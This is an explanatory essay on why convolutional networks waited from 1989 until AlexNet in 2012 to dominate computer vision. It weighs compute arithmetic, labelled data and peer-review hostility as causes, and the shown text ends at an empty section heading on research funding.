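# What the long delay of convolutional networks teaches about spotting neglected AI methods

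## Convolutional networks and their long wait, 1989 to 2012

A convolutional network is a neural network that applies the same small learned filters at every position of an image. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Laboratories trained one to read handwritten postal codes in 1989, and from 1996 American banks used a later version to read the amounts on checks. But most researchers in computer vision, the field that builds programs to interpret images, kept using other methods until October 2012, when a convolutional network won the field's best-known recognition contest by a wide margin. The winner closely resembled the networks of the 1990s but was about a thousand times larger.

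People disagree about why the field took so long to adopt convolutional networks. The question has some practical interest, because a method that few people work on today may be as promising as convolutional networks were in 2000, or may simply be no good.

### How a convolutional network works

A neural network is built from simple arithmetic units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. A fully connected network, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before, suits images badly. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, pointed out that a first layer of only a hundred units, fed with several hundred pixels, has tens of thousands of weights. Such a network also makes no use of which pixels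 are next to each other, so scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not change the result of training.

A convolutional network works on small patches instead. Take a crude seven on a grid of five by five pixels, with 1 for ink and 0 for paper, and a filter of four weights that picks out ink with paper beneath it:

```
image         filter     feature map
1 1 1 1 0     +1 +1      2  2  1  0
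0 0 0 1 0     -1 -1      0 -1  0  1
0 0 1 0 0                0  0  0  0
0 0 1 0 0                0  1  1  0
0 0 0 0 0
```

The network computes the top left number of the feature map by laying the filter over the top left corner of the image, multiplying each weight by the pixel under it, and adding the results: 1 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 2. It then moves the filter one pixel at a time, repeating the calculation until it has covered all sixteen positions. The largest values fall along the bar of the seven, where ink lies above paper. Each number in the map is the output of one unit, which has four inputs rather than twenty-five. All sixteen units use the same four weights. A real network has many filters side by side, each producing its own map.

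The next step, pooling (LeCun and colleagues called it subsampling), makes the map coarser by replacing each two-by-two block of numbers with its average. The top half of the map shrinks to 0.75 and 0.5. If the seven moves one pixel to the right, six of the eight numbers in the top half change, but the two averages are still 0.75 and 0.5. In the bottom half, the averages change from 0.25 and 0.25 to 0 and 0.5, so pooling makes the network only partly tolerant of the shift. Even partial tolerance is useful because people put the corner of a seven in slightly different places. Later layers apply new filters to the pooled maps, combining strokes into corners and corners into whole shapes, and the last layer gives a score for each possible answer.

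Nobody picks the weights by hand. Training starts from random ones. A program runs a labelled image through the network and computes a loss E, a number that measures how far the output lies from the correct answer. It then works backwards from the last layer to the first, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much a small change in each weight w would alter E, and moves every weight a short step in the direction that reduces the loss:

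w ← w − ε ∂E/∂w

where ε sets the size of the step. This is backpropagation combined with gradient descent, and the program repeats it over thousands of images, many times. Shared weights call for one amendment. The program computes a derivative for each connection as if its weight were separate, then adds up the derivatives that belong to the same weight, sixteen of them in the example above.

Sharing matters because a network with many free weights can fit its training images and still misread new ones. LeCun and colleagues summarised theory and experiment on this in a formula:

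E_test − E_train ≈ k (h/P)^α

The left side is the gap between the error on new images and the error on the training images, P is the number of training images, h measures the capacity of the network, k is a constant and α lies between 0.5 and 1. Fewer free weights mean a smaller h and a smaller gap. LeNet-5, the main network in their paper, had 345,308 connections but only 60,000 free weights. The formula also implies that a much larger network needs many more labelled images to keep the gap small.

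### From the neocognitron to AlexNet

The architecture came before the widespread use of backpropagation, the training method that made it useful. *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) described a network of alternating layers modelled on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's theory of the visual cortex. Its "S-cells" detected features, using identical connections at every position, and its "C-cells" responded if any of several neighbouring S-cells did, so the network tolerated shifts in the input's position. But it learned from unlabelled patterns, by strengthening the connections to whichever cells responded most. Control theorists had described the idea behind backpropagation in the early 1960s, and it became popular among neural network researchers only after 1986.

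LeCun's group put the two together. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (LeCun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) described the first postal-code network, and *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* followed with a version that had about a quarter as many free weights. For this version, the group used 9,298 handwritten digits from mail passing through the Buffalo, New York post office and 3,349 printed ones. The network misread 3.4% of the test images. To bring the error down to 1%, it had to reject 9% of the handwritten digits as doubtful. About half the mistakes came from digits badly separated from their neighbours, and another quarter from wrong labels.

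LeNet-5, a larger successor, misread 0.95% of the digits in a new benchmark, or 0.8% after the group added artificially distorted copies to the training set. It became the core of a check reader that the NCR Corporation sold to banks and that entered service in June 1996. The 1998 paper gives the reader's volume as millions of checks a month in one passage and millions a day in another. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio give the monthly figure in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*.

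By then convolutional networks had a serious rival in the support vector machine, which separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest margin. Only the examples closest to the boundary determine its position. On the digit benchmark, versions of this method had error rates between 0.8% and 1.4%, hardly worse than LeNet-5, with no built-in knowledge of images. The ordinary version needed about 14 million multiply-and-add steps per digit. A slimmed-down version needed 650,000, about 60% more than LeNet-5, and had an error rate of 1.1%. A newcomer choosing a method in 1998 had no overwhelming reason to choose the convolutional network.

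In Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that a 2008 course at Princeton left him thinking neural networks "had become a backwater". Attempts to apply them to larger and more complex images had gone badly, and many researchers had moved to support vector machines and other methods with tidier mathematics.

Graphics processors and a large collection of labeled images then became available, both developed independently of convolutional networks. Graphics processors are chips designed for video games. They have hundreds of small calculating units that work in parallel, and the arithmetic of neural networks is easy to divide among them. The image collection, ImageNet, was released by Fei-Fei Li's team in 2009 and contains some 15 million photographs that people have sorted into about 22,000 categories. An annual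 contest used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training images. Support vector machines won the contest in 2010 and, with slightly better results, in 2011.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, in the ImageNet contest under the team name SuperVision. The contest measured top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among a system's five best guesses. In the official results from ImageNet (2012), SuperVision scored 15.3% and the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI, scored 26.2%. The winning entry used extra training images from a larger ImageNet release, but SuperVision's other entry, restricted to the supplied images, scored 16.4%, so the extra data explain little of the gap. The best entries from Tokyo, Oxford and a Xerox–INRIA team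 were within one percentage point of each other, at around 27%. All three relied on hand-designed descriptions of image patches, and two fed these to support vector machines.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2017), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a reprint of their 2012 paper with a new prologue, list several changes from older designs. One was a simpler response curve, max(0, x), which in a small trial let a network reach the same training error six times faster. Another was "dropout", which switches off units at random during training so that the network relies less on any one of them. The plainest difference is scale:

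| Network | Free weights | Training images | Training time and machine | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postal-code network | 2,578 | 9,840 | 3 days, one Sun workstation | Le Cun and colleagues |
| LeNet-5 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 2–3 days, one 200 MHz processor | LeCun and colleagues |
| AlexNet | 60 million | 1.2 million | 5–6 days, two graphics processors | Krizhevsky and colleagues |

The number of weights grew more than twenty-thousandfold, while the training time only doubled. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that the main limits on their network's size were their processors' memory and how long they were willing to train it.

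### Two explanations of the delay

According to the compute account, convolutional networks succeeded late because cheap computation came late ("compute" means the amount of calculation used to train or run a system). Krizhevsky and colleagues write in their prologue that deep networks "needed far more labeled data and hugely more computation" than the 1980s could offer. LeCun and colleagues reported that in 1989 a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have needed several weeks of training and more data than they had, so they did not consider it. Collecting millions of labelled photographs would also have been hugely expensive before web search and online crowdwork. On this view, the researchers who left for support vector machines chose sensibly given the computers they had. The computer scientist Richard Sutton later presented the importance of computation as a general lesson about AI research.

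According to the institutional account, funding, software, peer review and research fashion determined when convolutional networks succeeded. In the same prologue, Krizhevsky and colleagues write that, around the time of AlexNet's victory, the leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. They also write that most vision researchers assumed no network could ever learn to classify objects in natural images merely from labelled examples. Where such beliefs prevail, a method gets fewer students, less money and poorer software, and so improves more slowly, which seems to confirm the beliefs. The chips and the data also depended on people's choices. Engineers built graphics processors for games, and what Sara Hooker calls the hardware lottery, in which an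 idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better, could have turned out differently. Understanding AI reports that a mentor told Li she had taken the idea for ImageNet "way too far". On this view, convolutional networks could have succeeded sooner if people had chosen differently.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who argue about this history often confuse three questions: why convolutional networks took so long to succeed, whether they could have succeeded earlier, and whether anyone could have known that they would succeed.

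Whether convolutional networks could have succeeded earlier is a separate question from whether anyone could have predicted their success. If the price of computation fixed the date almost to the year, no conference or funding agency could have brought it forward much, but a careful observer in 1998 might have forecast the outcome by working out how large a network the task required and when such a network would become affordable. If hostile reviewers instead delayed the method by ten years, it could have succeeded earlier, but it does not follow that anyone had good grounds to expect this. The reviewers might have been wrong and still have judged reasonably on the evidence they had. Similarly, showing that a 1990s laboratory could have trained a better network does not show that it had any reason to try.

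Each question also needs its own kind of evidence. Letters, reviews and budgets help explain why things happened as they did, while calculations and re-run experiments help establish what was feasible. Only measurements available at the time can establish what people could have known, because hindsight biases all other evidence. Whether convolutional networks were late also depends on the application. Banks benefited from them in 1996, and the long wait was for the recognition of ordinary objects in ordinary photographs.

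### What counts as a neglected method

A neglected method is one that few researchers work on, whatever its eventual worth, while an unpopular method is one that researchers hold in low regard. Hundreds of people can work on a method that their colleagues despise, and a method can be neglected because hardly anyone has heard of it. Convolutional networks in the 2000s were both neglected and unpopular, which makes it easy to confuse the two.

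To show that a method fails, researchers must test it with everything it needs and find that it still loses. A test proves little if there is a missing input, meaning something the method needs from outside itself, such as labelled data, suitable chips or usable software. In the 1980s many researchers found deep networks very hard to train and concluded that learning from random starting weights was too difficult. Krizhevsky and colleagues call that conclusion incorrect because the trials had lacked data and computation. Defenders of any failed method can claim that an input was missing, so the claim is worth considering only when they can name the input and say roughly how much of it would be enough.

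The definition leaves out eventual worth because counting only methods that later succeeded would make neglect look like an excellent sign. A forecaster needs the base rate, which is the share of neglected methods in a defined group that later succeed. The forecaster also needs some idea of how common false alarms are, meaning promising early signals from methods that never succeed.

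## Compute arithmetic and modern re-runs of the early networks

Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) is the best-known general version of the compute account. He argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit ever more computation have far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He gives vision only four sentences and no dates, so his argument needs more detail before anyone can test it on the years between 1989 and 2012.

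### Sutton's argument, step by step

1. The price of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially.
2. Researchers nevertheless work as if the computation available to them were fixed, because a typical project ends before the fall in price makes much difference.
3. With computation fixed, building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. It always helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying.
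4. In the long run the gains level off. The built-in knowledge even hinders progress, because it complicates the method and takes up time that people could have spent on using more computation.
5. The breakthrough eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search or learning.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general procedures for discovering structure and leave the discovering to the machine.

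The levelling-off is clear in vision, where systems built on hand-designed descriptions of image patches were improving only slightly each year when AlexNet overtook them.

The claim that researchers ignored the falling price of computation fits the evidence less well. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates the compute used for prominent machine learning results since 1959. Until 2012, that compute doubled about every two years, roughly in step with Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors per chip. The slumps in AI funding are hardly visible in the trend. Researchers who trained networks evidently used each new generation of machines, but their runs did not yet grow faster than the machines improved. After 2012, the doubling time dropped to 3.4 months. The early estimates are accurate only to within a factor of ten, but that is enough to show a trend over fifty years.

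Sutton's timescale is also vague. He writes that massively more computation arrives over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", but the delay for convolutional networks was twenty-three years. Michael Nielsen, who wrote a textbook on neural networks, complains that "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, and so gives no guidance on what to work on in the next ten. His example is Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. It examined about 200 million positions a second, but evaluated them using roughly 8,000 features, many from expert knowledge of chess. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that a modern self-taught program running on 1997 hardware would have lost badly to Deep Blue.

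*Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) examines how closely twenty years of papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, followed Sutton's lesson, and whether those that followed it more closely were cited more. Three language models read the titles and abstracts of 200 papers a year and scored each paper from 0 to 10 on five questions, including how strongly it favored learning over hand engineering and how much its method would improve with more computation. Among papers from 2005 to 2012, a stronger preference for learning did not reliably go with more citations. From 2013 it usually did, and among papers from 2016 each extra point went with about 1.9 times as many citations. Higher scores for scaling with computation already went with more citations among papers from 2008. A greater emphasis on search, which Sutton recommends alongside learning, went with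 fewer citations among papers from 2016 to 2021.

This timing is weak evidence that the field first learned the lesson from AlexNet. Citations measure popularity, and the figures for older papers partly reflect later tastes because Yousefi and Collins counted citations in 2024. They also had no scores from human readers to compare with the models' scores.

### Convolution as built-in knowledge

Sutton's passage on vision is hard to reconcile with his conclusion. He writes that modern networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but three paragraphs later he lists space, objects and symmetries among the things researchers should not build in. The designers of a convolutional network build in knowledge of space and of a symmetry when they decide, before any training, that it will combine neighbouring pixels first and treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears.

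Convolution builds a good deal of prior knowledge about images into a network. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, which makes about 35,000 weights. With separate filters for every position, the layer would have about 100 million weights. If every unit also took input from the whole image, the layer would have about 40 billion, and each image would need some 400 times as many multiplications. Le Cun and colleagues wrote in 1989 that a network generalises well only if its architecture contains some prior knowledge of the problem, and in their abstract they describe the postal-code network as ["highly constrained and specifically designed for the task"](Le Cun and colleagues).

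The roboticist Rodney Brooks's first objection to Sutton, in *A Better Lesson*, is that people designed the front end of these networks to cope with objects anywhere in the picture. He argues that making a network learn this for itself would multiply the cost of training by many orders of magnitude. He adds that people also choose the architecture and training procedure, and that collecting and labelling millions of images is another way of putting human knowledge in. In his view, human ingenuity has moved from one part of the work to another, and a fair comparison would count the total cost.

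The first reader to comment on Brooks's post gives the best reply. Large banks of learned filters beat hand-designed descriptions of image patches, the reader points out, so Sutton is right about that kind of engineering. The goal is to build in knowledge that excludes wrong solutions without excluding right ones. Convolution comes close because it fixes where a filter applies but leaves open what the filter detects, whereas the older systems fixed both.

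The reply supports a modest version of Sutton's lesson, that building in less usually wins, but it does not address Brooks's point about labels. Sutton has since conceded something similar about language models, saying in September 2025 that they use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" (quoted in Anna Rogers, 2026).

Vision transformers, which a Google team introduced in 2020, remove most of the convolution. They cut an image into square patches and learn which patches to combine, however far apart they are. The early versions scored a few points lower than convolutional networks of similar size when trained only on the 1.2 million ImageNet contest images, but slightly higher when first trained on up to 300 million images. With enough data, a network can do without much of what convolution supplies, as Sutton would expect. The designers still build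 in some spatial knowledge by choosing the patches and applying the same weights to each.

With little compute, the result reverses. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) note in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that a miniature vision transformer with about the same compute as the 1989 postal-code network failed to match it. This is the nearest thing in vision to a test of Nielsen's guess about chess, and it supports his guess. How much knowledge to build in depends on how much computation and data are available, so Sutton's lesson is hard to use as a forecast. In 1998, for example, someone who preferred the method with less built-in knowledge would have chosen the support vector machine over the convolutional network.

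### How much calculation AlexNet needed

To estimate the compute for a training run, count the multiply-adds needed to process one image. By the convention in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, each counts as two FLOP. Working backwards through the network costs about twice as much as running it forwards, because the program computes one set of derivatives for the weights and another for each layer's inputs. The two passes together therefore cost three times the forward pass:

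training FLOP ≈ 2 × 3 × (multiply-adds per image) × (images presented)

The first postal-code network used about 64,000 multiply-adds per image. Its training set of 7,291 digits went through the network 23 times, making 167,693 presentations:

6 × 64,000 × 167,693 ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP

The run took three days, or 259,200 seconds, so the Sun workstation managed about 250,000 FLOP/s.

AlexNet used about 0.75 billion multiply-adds per image, and its 1.2 million images went through 90 times:

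6 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

OpenAI gives 4.7 × 10¹⁷ for this calculation, presumably from less rounded inputs, and Erdil and Besiroglu use the same figure. OpenAI also checked it against the hardware and training time. Two graphics cards rated at 1.58 trillion FLOP/s each, running for five and a half days at a third of their rated speed, perform about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. The two estimates agree much more closely than the factor of two or three that OpenAI aims for.

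Training AlexNet took about seven million times as much computation as training the 1989 network. Each image needed some 12,000 times as many operations, and training used about 640 times as many image presentations. The run would have taken 60,000 years at the speed of the 1989 workstation, and takes five and a half days at one teraFLOP/s (a trillion operations a second).

### When a laboratory could have paid for it

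In December 1996, ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories, became the first computer to sustain a teraFLOP/s. The American government had paid for it to simulate nuclear weapons, and a vision group would have had trouble getting time on it.

UC Irvine's *Custom-Built Supercomputer Tops One Gigaflop Sustained for $50,000* (November 1997) announced a cluster of PCs that ran a physics simulation at 1.01 gigaFLOP/s, or about a billion operations a second. At that rate, a teraFLOP/s would have cost about $50 million, far more than a university department could afford.

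In 2000, researchers used a Linux cluster called Bunyip, with 196 Pentium III processors, to train a neural network with 1.73 million weights on 9 million examples of printed Japanese characters. The cluster cost $150,913 and averaged 163 gigaFLOP/s during training, which works out to under $1 million per teraFLOP/s. The graphics cards used to train AlexNet went on sale in late 2010 at about $500 each.

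| Machine | Year | Sustained rate | Price | Time for AlexNet's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun workstation | 1989 | 250,000 FLOP/s | – | 60,000 years |
| Irvine cluster | 1997 | 1.01 gigaFLOP/s | $50,000 | 15 years |
| Bunyip | 2000 | 163 gigaFLOP/s | $151,000 | 33 days |
| Two graphics cards | 2012 | about 1 teraFLOP/s | about $1,000 | 5–6 days |

The rates come from different programs, some of which suit their machines better than others, so the table is only good for orders of magnitude. The 33 days for Bunyip is certainly an underestimate. AlexNet's training procedure adjusted all 60 million weights after every 128 images, which is less than one image for each of Bunyip's processors, and it did this about 840,000 times. Each adjustment involves about 240 megabytes of numbers. Sending them once over an ordinary 100-megabit-per-second office network of the period takes 19 seconds,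 so sending them 840,000 times takes six months. Dividing the work more cleverly would have reduced this time, but someone would first have had to invent a way to do it.

Nobody gets such a network right at the first attempt. Suppose a group needs the equivalent of a hundred full runs in a year to find a design that works. That number is a guess, but a reasonable one for people who do not yet know which tricks matter. Those runs would require about 1.5 teraFLOP/s, day and night. That much computing would have cost $75 million at Irvine's price in 1997 and about $1.4 million at Bunyip's in 2000. If the price of ordinary processors then halved every eighteen months to two years, the cost would have fallen to $100,000, a large but conceivable equipment grant, between 2006 and 2008. By 2008 a graphics card rated at about a teraFLOP/s cost a few hundred dollars, and a handful of them would have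 been enough, provided that someone could program them.

### Karpathy's re-run of the 1989 network

The arithmetic so far is based on AlexNet's methods. Better methods might have made up for slower machines, and Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, tested this in 2022. He rebuilt the first postal-code network from its published description and trained it on a laptop in about 90 seconds. He then improved it with techniques the original group had not used, without changing the network's size. Chameleon's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now"* (2023) provides teaching notebooks for repeating the experiment.

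| Version | Training images | Errors on 2,007 test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original result, 1989 | 7,291 | 102 |
| Re-run with the original method | 7,291 | 82 |
| New loss function and new rule for adjusting weights | 7,291 | 72 |
| The same, plus images shifted by up to a pixel | 7,291 | 43 |
| The same, plus dropout and the response curve max(0, x) | 7,291 | 32 |
| Original method with more data | 50,000 | 54 |
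| All the changes with more data | 50,000 | 24 |

Modern techniques alone removed about 60% of the errors. They made training take almost four times as long, which at 1989 speed would have meant nearly twelve days instead of three. That would have been tedious but feasible. The largest reduction, from 72 errors to 43, came from shifting the images, and LeCun's group was already training on artificially distorted digits by 1998. At least some of the improvement therefore depended on having the idea rather than on faster computers.

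The extra data would have required far more training time than the table suggests. Karpathy ran the 50,000 images through the network 100 times, for a total of five million presentations, thirty times as many as in 1989. This would have taken three months on the Sun workstation. He is right that a larger dataset is an effective way to improve the 1989 system without slowing it down in use, but the training time is a serious objection.

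The experiment has other limits. Karpathy believed the original digits were lost, so he simulated them by shrinking images from a later collection, and he had to guess at details that the paper leaves out. He also judged each change on the same 2,007 test images, which tends to favour changes that happen to suit those images. Error counts this small vary by five or six by chance, so the difference between 32 errors and 24 may mean little, but the fall from 82 to 32 is too large to be chance.

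The most serious limit of the re-run is that it used digits rather than photographs. Once the error rate on small grey images of single digits is below 2%, there is little left for a clever designer to improve. Karpathy ran out of easy improvements at that point. He noted that several important later inventions help only in much larger networks, and concluded that in 1989 he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

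### Dividing the credit between compute, data and algorithms

Hernandez and Brown (2020) tried to measure how much computation better methods save in photograph recognition by tracking the compute needed to train a network as accurate as AlexNet. That requirement fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, while Moore's law would have cut the cost of the hardware by a factor of 11. The result depends on the target accuracy, however. With more computation, even an old design soon reaches an easy target, so better methods seem to matter little, but no practical amount of computation will get it to a hard enough target, so methods seem to account for nearly all the progress.

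Erdil and Besiroglu avoided a single target by fitting a formula to published results for image classifiers from AlexNet onwards:

accuracy ≈ σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C increases with the logarithm of training compute, and D increases with the logarithm of the number of training images. Both also increase with the year, to account for better methods. Because the two factors are multiplied, a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy.

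Credit is hard to divide among the changes because the value of each depends on what is already in place. In Karpathy's figures, the modern techniques removed 50 errors when applied first, and the extra data then removed 8. When the data came first, it removed 28 and the techniques then removed 30. Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each change's contribution over all possible orders. For Karpathy's figures, this average gives the techniques 40 of the 58 errors removed, or 69%, and the data 31%, though some of this credit belongs to the longer training.

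For photographs, Erdil and Besiroglu attributed 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, a 2015 convolutional network, to algorithms and 35% to compute. From AlexNet to a very large 2022 vision transformer, they attributed a little over 40% each to algorithms and compute, and about 15% to data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises the range across all their comparisons as 25–70% for algorithms, 30–55% for compute and 10–30% for data. Better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy about every nine months, with an uncertainty range of four to 25 months.

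Neither study covers the years before 2012, and extending their rates backwards would be rash. After AlexNet, thousands of people worked on convolutional networks and had fast machines to test their ideas on. Some of the progress the studies credit to algorithms is therefore an indirect result of cheap computing power. It may also be a result of the method's popularity, as the institutional account would predict.

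### Which dates the arithmetic rules out

AlexNet was also more accurate than it needed to be. With a tenth of its compute, Erdil and Besiroglu's formula gives an accuracy of 54% on the first guess, against 61% for the full run. The best hand-designed system that Krizhevsky and colleagues cite scored 54% on images from the 2010 contest. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the formula may fail outside the range of networks they fitted, so this is a rough estimate. If it is roughly right, a network with a tenth of AlexNet's compute would have matched its competitors. A machine of Bunyip's speed and price could have done a hundred runs of that size in a year, ignoring communication delays between processors.

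The methods of 2019 lower the threshold further, to a forty-fourth of AlexNet's compute. That is about 10¹⁶ FLOP, which would take 18 hours on Bunyip or four months on the Irvine cluster of 1997. Nobody in 1997 knew those methods, and finding them took many experiments on faster machines. But because better methods could lower the threshold, the field did not simply have to wait for hardware to reach it.

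Limits on computing power do rule out a network like AlexNet in 1989. Even with the computational savings available by 2019, the Sun workstation would have needed more than a thousand years to train one. In the early 1990s, no computer in the world could have trained AlexNet's own design within a month, and for the rest of that decade the run would have required a national laboratory's budget. From 2000 to about 2005, a large company that believed in the method could have afforded it, and from some point between 2006 and 2008, so could an ordinary university group. The price of computation therefore does not rule out AlexNet from 2000 onward.

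The need for labelled photographs narrows the range. A group using Bunyip in 2000 would have had no ImageNet, and would have had to pay people to sort a million pictures. The contest's organisers, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), credit the 2012 breakthrough to the training data together with an efficient program and graphics processors. LeCun (2019), in *Deep Learning Hardware*, likewise writes that software, as well as hardware, has greatly influenced progress in neural networks. ImageNet appeared in 2009, when the necessary computation already cost only a few thousand dollars, so the price of computation cannot explain the last three years of the delay. Three years is not long for people to notice a new dataset, write the programs and find a design that works. It is harder to explain why nobody had collected the photographs or written the programs sooner,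 and the answer lies in what people chose to fund, build and publish.

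## Funding, software and peer review in the record

According to the institutional account, rejected papers and scarce grants weaken a method's results, and weak results lead to more rejections and fewer grants.

How much harm such a loop does depends on its links. Suppose hostile reviewers drive away 10% of a method's researchers, and each trip round the loop passes on a share g of the previous loss:

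total loss = 10% × (1 + g + g² + …) = 10% ÷ (1 − g)

The loop has four links: from money and acceptances to researchers, from researchers to tools and data, from tools and data to results, and from results back to money and acceptances. The share g is the product of their strengths. If every link passes on 90% of the damage, g is 0.66 and the loss nearly triples, to 29%. If every link passes on 70%, g is 0.24 and the loss grows only to 13%. A single weak link is enough to prevent much amplification. Most stories about this period concern rejected papers, which bear on only part of the loop.

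### How few researchers there were

Many researchers worked on neural networks in general. In *Neurons Spike Back*, a sociological history of AI, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) found 106,278 publications on neural networks in a database of scientific papers, and 65,522 on symbolic AI, the older approach based on explicit rules and logic. Other papers clearly cited the neural network publications more from the mid-1990s, just when neural networks are supposed to have gone out of fashion.

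The search terms explain part of the puzzle. They include work in any science that fitted a small neural network to measurements, and they leave out support vector machines, which displaced neural networks among machine learning researchers. *Deep Learning in Science* (Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier, 2020) follows a standard textbook in describing one wave of neural-network research in the 1980s and 1990s and another from about 2006. Both descriptions can be true if many people used neural networks around 2000 but few tried to improve them.

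Convolutional networks for photographs had even fewer followers. In an interview with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast about the history of the field, LeCun recalls Krizhevsky presenting AlexNet to a packed room in Florence in 2012. Krizhevsky did not explain what a convolutional network was, and LeCun estimates that only a handful of people there knew.

### The NIPS remark and the reviewers

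The most quoted evidence about peer review is a single sentence from 2003. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* that in 2000 the organisers of Neural Information Processing Systems (NIPS), a leading machine learning conference, had pointed out that the term "neural networks" in a submission's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. Support vector machines, Bayesian networks and variational methods had positive correlations.

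Simard and colleagues give no source or figure for the remark, and theirs is the earliest record of it that is easy to find. The organisers may well have made it in a talk to attendees. They did something similar ten years later. *NIPS 2010* (2010), a blogger's half-serious guide to getting a paper accepted, lists "subgradient", "polyhedral" and "treewidth" among the words associated with acceptance that year. John Platt, one of the three who reported the remark, had invented a widely used way of training support vector machines, so it is at least not the complaint of an embittered partisan.

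Nobody can recompute the correlation from public records, because the calculation needs the titles of rejected papers. Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2000 Venue Overview* lists 152 accepted papers but has no submission figures. An example with invented numbers shows the possible scale. If 40 submissions had the phrase in their titles and reviewers accepted 30% of papers overall, an unbiased process would accept about twelve of the 40, give or take three. If reviewers accepted only six, the correlation would be clearly negative, and the conference would have accepted about six fewer of these papers than expected.

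A correlation with titles is also a poor measure of bias against a method, because authors choose their titles. Perhaps beginners with routine applications still wrote "neural networks" while more skilful authors had moved to newer terms. ML Anthology's *NeurIPS 2000* lists *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* among the accepted papers. In it, Yoshua Bengio and two colleagues trained a neural network to predict the next word of a text, but the title doesn't contain the phrase "neural networks". Five years later the conference accepted a paper by Bengio, Le Roux and colleagues that does have the phrase in its title, *Convex Neural Networks*.

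A story about one rejection is weak evidence, because most papers of every kind were rejected and chance played a large part in the decisions. According to Paper Copilot's *NIPS 2003 Venue Overview*, the conference rejected 519 of 717 submissions that year, or 72%. In 2014 the organisers gave some submissions to two separate committees. The committees' disagreements implied that a second round of reviewing would have replaced about half the accepted papers.

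Reviewers had a principled objection to neural networks. A loss function is convex if its graph is a single bowl, so that moving downhill from any start leads to the lowest point. Support vector machines have convex losses, but networks with several layers do not, so nobody could guarantee that training them would reach a good solution. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2005 that people saw this as a major disadvantage, and they tried to answer it by recasting training as a convex problem. In his 2007 slides, *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun instead ridiculed the objection, describing an "acute convexivitis epidemic" in the NIPS community.

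The fullest accounts of hostility come from LeCun, Hinton and Bengio, who are all interested parties. They were defending their own work at the time, and the story of a long persecution now adds to their credit.

LeCun told Mitchell that neural networks had become a subject of mockery, and that he and his allies adopted the name "deep learning" partly to escape it. When NIPS refused them an official workshop in 2007, they held a "pirate workshop" nearby that drew hundreds of people. LeCun also describes a paper that the vision conference CVPR rejected shortly before AlexNet. It used a convolutional network to label every pixel of an image with the kind of object it belonged to, matched the best existing results and ran fifty times faster than its closest competitor. He remembers one reviewer asking why anyone would learn features that a person could design. Bengio recalls in Deep Dojo's *A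 Firsthand History of Deep Learning* that he had to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks, because they feared rejection.

The same people also say some things against their own interest, which deserve more weight for that reason. Hinton says in Deep Dojo that rival methods of the 1990s were easier for novices and "did as well or better than neural nets on many problems". LeCun says there that the convolutional networks of the early 1990s would have done far worse than classical systems on the vision datasets of the time, which had a few thousand training images. The networks learned the training images perfectly but misread new ones.

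That is hard to reconcile with LeCun's *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, in which he blames the field for abandoning neural networks for over ten years "despite ample empirical evidence" that they worked. The evidence was ample for handwriting. In 2003 Simard and colleagues' convolutional network misread 0.4% of the standard test digits, against 0.6% for the best support vector machine they cite. For photographs, the results available in 2003 supported a reviewer who preferred other methods. The CVPR reviewers of 2011 have less excuse, since LeCun's group had competitive results by then.

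Among machine learning researchers, the hostility ended before AlexNet. LeCun dates the change to 2007 or 2008, when his papers began to reach reviewers who knew the subject. *Interesting Neural Network Papers at ICML 2011* (2011), a blog post about another large machine learning conference, reported four sessions on neural networks and said that authors were again using the "once disreputable" word "neural". The hostility lasted longer in computer vision. According to LeCun, in 2012 CVPR was rejecting papers for using neural networks, and by 2014 it was rejecting papers for not using them.

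### Money for researchers

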